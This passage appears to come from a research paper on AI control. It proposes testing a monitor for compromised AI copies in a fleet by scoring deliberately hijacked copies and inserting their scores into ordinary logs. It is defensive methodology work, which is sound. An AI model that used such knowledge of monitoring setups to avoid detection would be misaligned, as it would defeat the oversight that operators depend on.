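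Running 10,000 copies for 30 periods, with 300 tasks per copy in each period, would take 90 million tasks, which is probably too many for most academic groups. A company that already runs such a fleet could use its logs instead. It could hijack a few hundred copies in an isolated test, score them with the usual monitor, and insert their scores into the logs of normal periods, much as Brown and colleagues mixed attacks into ordinary traffic. The logs would preserve the real correlation between normal copies. The inserted scores would have to come from the same kinds of task and the same software version as the scores around them. Otherwise, the pooled test might detect a difference in tasks or software instead of the compromise.
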